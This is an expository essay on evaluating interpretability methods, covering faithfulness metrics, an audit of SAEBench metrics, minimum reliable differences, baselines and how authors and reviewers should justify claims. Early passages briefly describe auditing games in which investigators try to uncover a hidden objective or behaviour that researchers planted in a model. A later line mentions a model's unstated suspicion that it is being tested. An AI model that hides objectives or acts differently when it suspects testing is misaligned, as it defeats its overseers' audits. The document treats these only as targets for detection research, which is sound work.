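Suppose a film-review classifier calls every review containing "but" positive. To test whether explanations help developers find this fault, a researcher could give two groups an hour with the same reviews and outputs, show word scores to only one group, and count how many developers in each group find it. If the test is about decisions, such as how an editor corrects the classifier's labels, the comparison group should see the labels without explanations. Otherwise the researcher would credit the explanations for help that came from the labels.

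In one impressive task-based result, which Joshi and colleagues cite, interpreted concepts improved the play of chess grandmasters (Schut et al., 2023). The search for a hidden objective that Marks and colleagues organised was an auditing game. In these games, an investigator, now often an AI agent, tries to uncover a behaviour that researchers have hidden in a model. Researchers score an interpretability tool by measuring how much better the investigator does with it than without it.

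### Interpretability tools against simple baselines

A tool may help and still not be worth using if something simpler helps as much. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to include the concept in its output. For example, a model steered toward the concept "Golden Gate Bridge" might have to answer an unrelated question while mentioning the bridge. A language model scored each steered response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent response about the bridge that is unrelated to the question gets 0.

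On two Gemma-2 models, simply asking for the concept in the prompt steered best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was also one of the simplest. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the difference as a direction:

$$w=\operatorname{mean}(h^+)-\operatorname{mean}(h^-).$$

SAEs did worse than this method at both jobs, even though Wu and colleagues had taken the concepts from the labels of SAE features.

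The comparison gave the simple method labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE's result depended on whether an automatic label described its feature correctly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to select and label the features, and SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on the same benchmark. This suggests that bad labels were probably a large part of the problem. But an SAE that needs labelled data loses much of its advantage over other methods that need it.

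When SAEs perform worse than a prompt, that counts against the claim that they are the best way to control a model. It is hardly evidence against the claim that an SAE feature describes something inside the model, since a prompt doesn't describe anything inside it.

Karvonen and colleagues made a comparison more directly relevant to explanation. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the target model's behaviour. It could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: an SAE, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in auditing games, but none led to better predictions than the transcript alone. The result held with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after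 Claude Fable 5 tuned the prompts and settings overnight. The result is more convincing because the research team includes developers of two of the tools.

The tools usually detected the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated that link for only 0.6% of the claims. The predictors could not intervene on the model, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The finding therefore doesn't cover activation patching or steering.

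Defenders of such tools often say the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause. Each time, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases is a small sample, and it is easier to see that a cause was guessable once someone has found it, but researchers who claim that a tool generates hypotheses should run this baseline.

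### Is usefulness enough?

In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, the highlights are random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose the film-review classifier labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly. A user who accepts every label is right 80 times, while one who reverses the label whenever punctuation is highlighted is right all 100 times without learning anything about the classifier's reasons.

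A milder version could easily happen by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, so they don't accept better performance as evidence of faithfulness.

The only true information the highlights give is whether the classifier is right, and a green or red light would show this equally well. A researcher could therefore include such a light, or the model's confidence, as a baseline. If users do no better with highlights than with the light, the choice of highlighted words added nothing. A forward test on the same reviews would not expose the trick, because a participant who had noticed the pattern could read a favourable review, see highlighted punctuation, and correctly predict that the classifier called it negative. Testing participants on altered reviews is better,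 because knowing that the classifier was right about the original doesn't show which words it depends on.

Nanda and colleagues (2025) defend a pragmatic approach, summarised by Joshi and colleagues, in which researchers choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards their ultimate goal. They then judge methods by results on those tasks, not by internal measures such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations. A pragmatist could reply to the thought experiment that the highlights served their purpose. If the goal had been to repair the classifier, the proxy should have been a repair task, and the highlights would have failed it. On this view, the experiment is a reason to choose tasks carefully, but not to demand faithfulness as well.

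Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the proxy but fail at the real goal. The highlights would stop helping as soon as users met reviews where plausibility no longer correlated with accuracy, and users could not have learned this from the original test. As a real example, they cite Kantamneni and colleagues' (2025) finding that probes built on SAE features fail when the data changes. Joshi and colleagues see this as a reason to evaluate and constrain SAEs better rather than discard them.

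The three activation-reading tools fit this argument. They had succeeded in auditing games, where researchers trained an unusual behaviour into the model and the activations contained signs of it that were absent from the prompt. They did not help with natural behaviour, where the cause was an ordinary part of the prompt. But researchers needed another task-based test to discover this, which supports the pragmatists' position. An author who claims only that a method is useful can reasonably rely on such tests, provided at least one uses data or behaviour unlike that used to develop the method.

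For some goals, such as detecting a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested, nobody can check whether the proxy is good. Karvonen and colleagues admit that their test is also a proxy, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt. They argue that if a tool fails to explain behaviour whose cause researchers can verify, that is a bad sign for cases where they can't verify it. Success would be weaker evidence that the tool works in those cases, because the hidden causes may be of a different kind.

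## Checking that the evaluation metric is reliable

Researchers need to test a metric before using it to compare SAEs. Suppose a team changes how it trains an SAE, and the SAE's score on a standard metric rises from 0.09 to 0.15. The new features may be better, but the old SAE might also have scored 0.15 on another run, or the metric might reward something other than good features. The two scores alone can't rule out either of these alternatives.

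Chanin lists five properties of a good metric:

- It tracks the truth wherever the truth is known, for instance on artificial data.
- It improves as the SAE trains.
- It gives nearly the same score when someone reruns it on the same SAE with another random seed.
- It separates better SAEs from worse ones by much more than its own noise.
- It ranks SAEs the same way when a researcher changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

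A metric needs all of these properties. For example, a metric that counted the features in an SAE's dictionary would give the same result every time and would separate large SAEs from small ones, but it would provide no evidence that the features mean anything.

Most of the list also applies to other interpretability methods. Attribution methods usually involve no training, but a researcher can give them more computation instead. For example, integrated gradients averages gradients at several points between an empty input and the real one, and Liu and colleagues found that its score rose as they used more points.

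### The SAEBench audit

In May 2026, Chanin audited six metrics from SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also used three of them: sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few SAE features; autointerp, which scores written descriptions of features; and RAVEL, the editing test with Tokyo and Paris. The sae-probes variant of sparse probing uses more carefully tuned classifiers and 113 datasets instead of five.

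The other two metrics delete features. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several professions, deletes the $N$ features that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more that classifier's performance drops than the others'. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. It deletes the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Both metrics are usually run with $N=10$.

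Chanin examined these metrics through three "lenses":

- **Reruns.** Each metric ran five times, with different seeds, on the same published SAE for Gemma-2-2B.
- **Known features.** Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and checked whether SAEs that had recovered the features more accurately also scored higher. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so this lens doesn't cover them.
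- **Training.** Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly as they trained. One set contained four very different SAEs. The other contained four variants that differed in a single setting, each trained from three random seeds.

| Metric | Standard deviation over reruns | Rank correlation with true quality | Score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five features | 0.002 | not tested separately | rises |
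| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.009 | 0.48 to 0.70 | rises |
| Autointerp | 0.004 | not testable | rises |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.001 | not testable | rises |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.008 | 0.65 | falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.022 | −0.64 | falls |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.010 | −0.03 | rises |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.010 | 0.60 | falls |

Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR. The case against SCR at large $N$ is strong, since better SAEs scored worse on artificial data and scores fell during training. At $N=10$, SCR tracked true quality fairly well, but a perfect SAE, built from the true features, still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP passed at most one of the two tests at each setting in the table.

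A falling score isn't conclusive by itself, because SAE training optimizes reconstruction and sparsity, and features could get worse in some respect while the training loss improves. A rising score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues observed an SAE whose explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

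The most reliable metric was sae-probes, probably because it uses so many datasets. With one feature, its standard deviation was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for ordinary sparse probing. But even sae-probes had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. On the set of four variants, only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between variants. Four of these were basic reconstruction measures, and the other three were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two versions of sae-probes. For nine of the 34 scores, a different variant came first with each training seed, compared with about 13 expected if winners were picked at random.

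The metrics also ranked the four similar variants almost independently of each other. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.08, compared with 0.44 when the SAEs were very different. Sparse probing with one feature even tended to reverse the ranking from sparse probing with ten features (−0.4). Each ranking covers only four SAEs, so any single correlation is rough, but the low average suggests that tuning an SAE by small gains on one benchmark is unreliable.

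### The minimum reliable difference

How large must a gap between two scores be before it means anything? If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ from the random seed, the difference between two independent scores has variance $2\sigma^2$. Chanin didn't know $\sigma$ and estimated it by $s$, the standard deviation over five reruns. Five runs give a rough estimate, so the calculation uses the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, whose two-sided 95% cut-off is 2.776:

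$$|\Delta|^*=2.776\times s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s.$$

For TPP with $N=50$, $s$ was 0.021, so two single-run scores must differ by about 0.083 for the difference to count. The average score was only 0.094. If the opening example used this metric, the rise from 0.09 to 0.15 is too small to count. With five-feature sae-probes, a gap of 0.008 is enough.

Averaging several runs of each SAE lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each, it becomes $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$, which is about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. (Chanin's figures of $1.6s$ and $1.0s$ are too low by this formula.) Three runs of each SAE would lower the TPP threshold to about 0.048, so a rise of 0.06 would be reliable.

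The value of $s$ doesn't transfer well between SAEs. For SCR with $N=500$, it was 0.007 on a Llama SAE and 0.060 on a GPT-2 SAE, so authors should measure it on the SAEs they compare. The threshold is for a single planned comparison, so comparing all six pairs among four SAEs requires a stricter one.

More importantly, rerunning a metric on the same SAEs measures only the metric's own noise. Reruns can show that one trained SAE scores higher than another, but a claim about a training method also has to hold when the SAEs are retrained with different seeds. Among Chanin's four variants, the training seed accounted for 68% of the variance in SCR scores at $N=20$, and the choice of variant for 15%.

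### Random, shuffled and partly frozen SAEs

Chanin also ran the metrics on two deliberately broken copies of a Gemma SAE. One had random weights, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active. The other kept its trained encoder, but Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each feature got another feature's direction.

| SAE | Sparse probing | sae-probes | Autointerp | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
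|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scored lowest or tied for lowest almost everywhere, and Chanin concludes that all six metrics detect it. This is doubtful for TPP, because the three runs on the trained SAE varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.029) that the drop from 0.046 to 0.002 is slightly below the minimum reliable difference.

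The two kinds of control remove different things, which may explain why this result looks better for the metrics than the one from the partly frozen SAEs, some of which scored close to fully trained ones. In an SAE with a frozen decoder, the encoder still trains and can learn to use random directions well. Such an SAE can do well on probing and autointerp because they depend only on when features are active, which the encoder determines. RAVEL also depends on the decoder. Its score collapses when shuffling breaks the match between encoder and decoder, but an SAE with a nearly frozen decoder, whose encoder could still adapt, scored as well as a trained one. RAVEL therefore seems to detect whether the encoder and decoder fit together, but not whether the SAE's directions are ones the model itself uses.

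The two studies got similar results when they randomised the encoder. With five features, Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scored 0.12 lower on probing than a trained SAE, and Chanin's random SAE scored 0.11 lower. Chanin found that the drop was larger than the noise. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE with random parts should score so far above guessing, and it's hard to see why it would on a strict metric.

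A good score on sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the table, is evidence that features are active on the right texts. However, the shuffled decoder also got a perfect score, so an author who wants to steer a model with those features needs other evidence about their directions.

### Metrics for written explanations

To test a faithfulness metric for written explanations, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced *diagnosticity*, the probability that a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Random numbers can serve as the unfaithful explanation when explanations are word scores, but random text would be too obviously bad to serve as an unfaithful written explanation.

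In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead changed what models believed. They made one copy of a model falsely believe that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. For the first copy, "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is the faithful explanation, and the same sentence with "lawyer" is the unfaithful one. A metric gets 1 point if it scores the faithful explanation higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Its diagnosticity is the average over all pairs. A metric that is right on 60 of 100 pairs, ties on 20 and is wrong on 20 has a diagnosticity of 0.70, compared with an expected 0.50 for random scoring.

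Four of the metrics alter the explanation and measure the change in the answer's probability. Filler Tokens replaces the explanation with dots, Early Answering cuts it short, Adding Mistakes inserts errors, and Paraphrasing rewords it. Rewording shouldn't change the probability if the explanation is faithful. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words contributed to the answer and to the explanation. Simulatability checks whether a smaller model predicts the answer better with the explanation than without it. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B.

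| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP (reasoning before the answer) | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
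| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Only Filler Tokens was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. This includes a fourth task, on analogies, whose results Zaman and Srivastava consider unreliable because the edits often failed. But Filler Tokens' performance was modest, since it still ranked the wrong explanation higher in about four out of ten pairs on multi-step questions with Gemma.

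Small scoring decisions changed the results. If Filler Tokens records only whether the answer changed, and ignores changes in probability, its score on fact-checking with Qwen drops from 0.83 to 0.50. In the first preprint, which counted ties as failures, Zaman and Srivastava reported that all the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. Simulatability scored 0.013 on fact-checking with Qwen in that version and 0.501 in the final one, which implies that about 98% of its pairs were ties rather than errors. Ties can't explain every change, since Filler Tokens with Gemma rose from 0.28 to 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava note in the final paper that counting only drops in probability, rather than changes in both directions, makes a large difference.

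The test has its own weaknesses. Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations to fit the edits, and they made the main edits by putting the false fact in the prompt. So the faithful explanation also repeats something the model has just read, and a metric might score it higher for that reason. Editing the weights instead made no significant difference except on fact-checking, where those edits often failed. The test also can't evaluate metrics that require the model to write a new explanation.

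An easier check is to see whether a metric ranks two models correctly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested this on two models, one of which seemed more faithful because its reasoning acknowledged hints more often. Some of the proposed metrics ranked the two in the wrong order. This check can catch bad metrics, but a metric that ranked models at random would be right half the time, so passing once is only weak evidence that a metric is reliable.

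### What to vary and what to report

The claim determines which sources of variation matter.

| Claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| This SAE scores higher than that one | The metric's random seed |
| This way of training SAEs is better | The training seed as well, and the model or layer |
| This attribution method works better on sentiment classifiers | Texts, datasets and retrained classifiers |
| This model's written reasoning is more faithful | Questions, prompt wording and repeated answers |
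| The result doesn't depend on an arbitrary setting | The number of features or words deleted, and what replaces them |

Changing the wording or format of a test can matter as much as changing the seed. Zaman and Srivastava found that replacing a whole explanation with a single "..." generally worked better than replacing every character with dots, but the choice of symbol made little difference. Authors should at least vary the settings they chose for convenience.

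A conclusion that rests on a difference between scores needs a confidence interval for that difference. The interval also has to reflect the variation relevant to the conclusion. A researcher with 10,000 reviews and two SAEs can get a very narrow interval by resampling the reviews, but this treats the two SAEs as fixed, so it can't support a claim about how to train SAEs. With only three training runs for each of two methods, it's better to report all six scores than to rely on an interval alone.

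Authors should also report an effect size. On sae-probes, a gain of 0.010 is above the threshold of 0.008, but the trained and random SAEs in Chanin's control experiment differed by 0.136, so the gain is only roughly 7% of that difference. This comparison is more informative than a p-value and gives readers a scale for a metric they may never have used.

### When two metrics disagree

Suppose method A beats method B on comprehensiveness for the film-review classifier, but B is better at finding planted words. Before trying to explain the conflict, the researcher should check that both gaps are larger than the noise. If either gap isn't, the results on that metric don't show which method is better. Noise may also explain much of the disagreement between SAEBench metrics on similar SAEs.

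If both gaps are reliable, the metrics may be measuring different properties. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how a model decides from whether the answer causally depends on the explanation's text. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measures how many SAE features are active both when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing, and separately measures how far the answer's probability drops when those shared features are ablated. These measurements can differ because features can be shared without affecting the answer. When metrics measure different properties, differing results don't contradict each other, so the author should report both and base the claim on the metric that measures the property being claimed.

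Hint tests of written reasoning are a harder case. Zaman and Srivastava applied Filler Tokens to reasoning that had failed a hint test because it didn't mention the hint. They counted the reasoning as faithful if replacing it with dots changed the answer. Reasoning that omits a hint can still influence the answer, so they reasonably advise against relying on hint tests alone. But they used the version of Filler Tokens that records only whether the answer changed, which did no better than chance with Qwen in their own test of metrics. That version may work better on hinted questions, but this would need checking.

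A metric may also favour a method because it shares a definition with that method, as deletion metrics do with LIME. Looking for a neutral metric doesn't necessarily help. Liu and colleagues found that when none of the methods matched the metric's definition, their ranking was more or less random. It is better to test both metrics on a case with a known answer, as close as possible to the real one, and drop any metric that fails. The paper should report which metric was dropped and why. If both metrics pass and still disagree, the paper should report that A is better on one and B on the other. Averaging the two scores would hide this disagreement and make the winner depend on how the author scaled them.

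Agreement between metrics also does not guarantee that they are reliable, because they can all fail to detect the same flaw. For example, the SAE with the shuffled decoder scored as high as the original on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp.

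## Writing the justification and reviewing it

A metric can give the same score on every rerun and still be the wrong one for a paper's claim. Authors therefore have to argue that the test fits the claim, and one paragraph is usually enough. It should cover:

- the claim, including the models and inputs it applies to
- the property that the test measures, such as faithfulness or plausibility
- the result that would have refuted the claim
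- the assumptions behind the test
- the controls
- the known weaknesses of the metric
- what remains untested

### A bad justification and a better one

Suppose authors claim that their new attribution method is faithful to the film-review classifier, and write:

> We follow prior work and report F1 against human rationales. Our method scores 0.57, which shows that its explanations are faithful.

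A better justification needs a different experiment. Suppose the authors run the deletion test on 500 new reviews, and the averages happen to match the earlier figures for "The plot is dull but the acting is superb". They could then write:

> We claim that, in English film reviews of up to 50 words, the three words our method marks affect this classifier's output more than three random words do. This is faithfulness only in the narrow sense of which words the output depends on. We deleted the marked words from 500 held-out reviews and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. We decided beforehand to drop the claim if it fell no further than when we deleted random words. It fell by 0.55, against 0.12 for random words (difference 0.43, 95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.46). We assume that the classifier does not react to broken text as such. Random deletion controls for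 this only partly, so we also replaced the words with words from other reviews instead of deleting them, which gave a difference of 0.36. We tested the three words only as a group, so we claim nothing about any single word. We have not tested other classifiers, longer texts, or whether the explanations help anyone.

The most important change is replacing the F1 with the deletion test. The F1 compares the marked words with the annotators' words, so it would be 0.57 whether or not the classifier used any of the marked words. If the classifier had ignored them, the deletion test would have shown it, because deleting them would have had no more effect than deleting random words.

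The new version also replaces "faithful" with a comparison that could turn out false, and limits it to the classifier and texts in the experiment. Choosing the refuting result beforehand ruled out deciding later that 0.14 against 0.12 was good enough. The random-word baseline is there because 0.55 means little on its own. The replacement test addresses the best-known weakness of deletion, and its smaller difference suggests that broken text may account for some of the effect. The sentence about groups stops readers from taking the result as evidence for the doubtful word "but". The new version can still cite earlier work for the formula, but it no longer gives that work as the reason for using the metric.

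### When only the F1 is available

Authors who have only the F1 must make a much smaller claim:

> The words our method marks overlap with the annotators' words more than random words would (kappa 0.31).

The justification needs to drop "faithful", along with verbs like "uses" and "relies on" that describe the classifier. Even "readers find our explanations convincing" would be too strong, because the annotators chose which words to mark and never saw the words the method chose. The paper reports kappa because it corrects for chance agreement.

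The classifier's 95% accuracy doesn't show that it uses the same words as people, because a classifier that mostly reacted to "but" could also be accurate if reviewers usually put the praise last. More annotations would make the F1 more precise without making it more relevant to the classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim as a separate failure from estimation error, which better statistics can fix.

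### Choosing between metrics that disagree

The better justification uses comprehensiveness and not sufficiency, and this choice can determine which explanation wins. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose one explanation of the film review marks only "superb" and another marks only "but":

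| Marked word | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "but" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Superb" scores best on sufficiency, and "but" scores best on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither metric is wrong. A marked word can mean "the output depends on this" or "this is enough for the output", and requiring faithfulness in general doesn't settle which. Researchers have to state which meaning they intend, and they can justify the choice by the explanation's form, the rules it has to satisfy, and its purpose.

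Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, stating the principal reasons. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, so testing whether applicants find them convincing would not be enough. But official guidance lets a lender choose whether to compare the applicant with the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. The larger shortfall is in credit history if people who just passed average 15 and 20, but in income if all applicants average 25 and 22. One purpose of the notices is to show applicants where they fell short, which arguably favours the comparison with people who just passed, since that is the level an applicant has to reach.

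### Weak justifications and how to spot them

| Weak justification | Signs of it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent alone | "Following X" is the only reason for the metric | Whether X made the same claim, and whether anyone has since criticised the metric |
| Selected examples | A few striking heat-maps, with no rule for choosing them | Results on a random sample, including failures |
| A plausibility test for a faithfulness claim | The results compare the method with people, but the conclusion is about what the model "uses" | Whether the score would change if the model used other words |
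| One metric chosen after the results | An unusual metric or setting, such as deleting the top 15% of words, with no explanation | Results for the usual metrics and settings |
| A missing baseline | A score with nothing to compare it to | The score of random words, a random model or an empty text |
| "Interpretable by design" | No test, because the model's structure supposedly guarantees a faithful explanation | The same tests as for any other method |

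Papers often use selected examples to evaluate explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues (2023), which found that one in three papers used only anecdotal evidence. Precedent seems to influence users as well as authors. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 16 had chosen a method partly for its popularity and only 10 for its research backing.

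The hardest case to detect is a metric chosen after seeing the results. An unusual setting may have an innocent explanation, so a reader should ask for the missing results before suspecting anything. The last row comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence. Researchers once described attention this way.

### Questions for a reviewer

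A reviewer could ask:

- If the claim were false, would these results look any different?
- What would a method with no information about the model score?
- How did the authors choose the examples, metric and settings, and what else did they try?
- Does the conclusion cover models or texts that the experiment did not?
- Could the metric's best-known weakness explain the result?

An objection is serious if the reviewer can describe a realistic situation in which the claim is false but the results would have been the same. The F1 in the bad justification is open to a serious objection, because a classifier that reacted only to "but" would get the same score. A reviewer who says "you should have looked for a circuit" is expressing a preference, because they haven't described such a situation. ACL Rolling Review scores a paper's soundness separately from how exciting the reviewer finds it, and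 this preference belongs in the excitement score.

Some objections fall in between. A reviewer of the better justification might point out that many randomly chosen words are function words such as "the" and "is", and ask for a baseline of random nouns and adjectives. If deleting random nouns and adjectives lowered the probability by 0.50, the claim about random words would still be true, but the method would have done little more than avoid function words. The request is reasonable because most readers would take the original result to mean more than that.

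Lan and colleagues describe an imaginary audit of a study that fails because of its choice of metric. The study uses activation patching to find the components that lead a model to label a patient's description "urgent". The prompts are sound and the main results can be reproduced, but the study measures only the probability of "urgent". When the auditors compare the model's score for "urgent" with its score for "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

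This can happen when a model is free to produce other words. Suppose a patch changes the probabilities as follows:

| | Urgent | Non-urgent | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| After | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

"Urgent" has become more probable, but the model now prefers "non-urgent". The study's claim is about the choice between the two labels, so the objection is enough to reject the paper. If the model could output only these two labels, the two measures would always move in the same direction, and the reviewer would have little reason to reject the paper for using one instead of the other.

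A mismatch that invalidates a claim does not always justify rejecting the paper. The authors can narrow the claim, as in the F1 example, and the reviewer then has to decide whether the narrower claim is still worth publishing.

### Proposed checklists

Joshi and colleagues offer authors a form with seven items: the quantity they measure, the causal rung of the method, the rung of the claim, whether the method reaches the claim's rung, the alternatives they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. The better justification covers all seven, while the bad one fails the fourth because it uses an association to support a claim about what affects the output. Weakening the verb wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the F1 doesn't measure the classifier's behaviour.

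The form has no item for a baseline, either. An author could complete it for a probe that does equally well on a random network, unless they thought to list this as an alternative. Méloux and colleagues propose a workflow that includes a baseline comparison. Authors specify what they want to explain, report how much error remains, determine whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, estimate uncertainty, compare the result with suitable nulls, and state the scope of the claim.

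Authors are most likely to skip the step about several explanations. Suppose six of the 84 possible sets of three words from the film review lower the probability by about 0.55, and all six contain "superb". The evidence then favours "superb" but doesn't show which other two words belong with it, so the authors should report all six sets. Running fewer tests can't narrow the choice, because an explanation that passes a full series of tests also passes any part of it.

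Méloux and colleagues argue that many improvements so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This is their answer to the objection that better methods will solve these problems without statistics. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always narrow the choice to one, because in small networks many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for both faithfulness and minimality. Researchers who care only about usefulness also need nulls, because a benchmark without them can reward a method that has found nothing.

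The replies are persuasive, and the work involved is less than it sounds. Shuffling labels or randomly rotating one layer's activations requires no retraining, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already saved.

Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, and Joshi and colleagues don't want their form to discourage it. The exemption should apply to individual claims rather than whole papers, so it doesn't cover a claim in an exploratory paper's abstract that the classifier "uses a praise feature".

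### Should a claim have to predict something new?

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues go further than either list and call for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To count as reproducible, an interpretation must hold on inputs unlike the original ones, not just when the code is rerun. A predictive claim specifies what the model will do under new conditions.

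They consider the first two properties necessary but not sufficient, and illustrate this with translation into Spanish, which usually requires a gender for "the doctor". If every doctor in the training texts is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active before a masculine word might represent either doctors or men, and we can't tell which from those texts. A sentence about a male teacher would help distinguish the two, because the neuron should be active only if it represents men. The distinction matters because the model seems to infer gender from the profession only if the neuron represents doctors.

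The film-review paper could include a similar test. If the classifier relies on "superb" regardless of context, it should wrongly label "A superb waste of an evening" as positive. The test could consist of 200 newly written sentences like this one, scored by the number of mistakes. This would be good evidence for a claim about how the classifier behaves in general, and it doesn't involve broken text. Requiring it of every paper would be excessive, since a claim about which words mattered in one existing review doesn't cover new reviews.

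Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards. Attention fails all three, while probing is reproducible but gets only a "maybe" for the other two. These grades are too broad to help a reviewer much, because the same method can be used in different ways. For example, the claim that moving attention away from a word will change the output is falsifiable, even though an attention heat map shown without a test is not.

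### Reviewing after publication

An argument that satisfied reviewers can later turn out to be wrong. Authors who used TPP to compare SAEs before May 2026 were following the standard benchmark, and readers of their papers may never learn about Chanin's audit. To address this problem, Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post criticisms, failed replications and partial results that now get lost in forum threads and private messages. The community would turn recurring criticisms into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If one proved wrong, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it.

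Lan and colleagues record the objections that standards may discourage new ideas, be hard to define, come too early, or go out of date as techniques change. Some researchers also think it is enough that a method works in practice. Lan and colleagues answer that the guidelines would be minimal and open to revision, that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last, and that someone still has to define "works". They also concede that the platform has no users yet, and that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

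A checklist can mislead an auditor. For example, their list of red flags includes relying mainly on subjective human scores. That warning makes sense for a claim about a circuit, but an auditor who applied it to a claim about plausibility would reject the right kind of evidence.

Recording what each claim depends on is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. Authors can start without a platform by writing which metric supports which claim. It is much less certain that enough researchers would review continuously. Lan and colleagues admit that this work now earns little credit, and hope public portfolios of reviews will change that.

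### Degrees of faithfulness

Reviewers and authors also have to decide whether a test can support a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness or a judgment of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg observed in 2020 that researchers typically looked for a counterexample and then declared a method unfaithful. They considered this unproductive because every method will fail on some inputs, and they called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They saw faithfulness as graded and asked for ways to show that a method is faithful enough to be useful, but left the formal definition to others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows them in treating the result of a faithfulness check as a matter of degree.

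Suppose the 500 reviews in the better justification include 60 with a negation such as "not bad":

| Reviews | Number | Fall for marked words minus fall for random words |
|---|---|---|
| Without negation | 440 | 0.48 |
| With negation | 60 | 0.06 |
| All | 500 | 0.43 |

A reviewer who wanted a yes-or-no verdict could call the method unfaithful because of the "not bad" example, or faithful because of the overall result of 0.43. Users need to know that the method does well on most reviews but poorly on those with negation, and either verdict would hide this. The graded report is better, provided nobody reads 0.43 as "43% faithful". It is a difference in probability under one test, which has its own assumptions.

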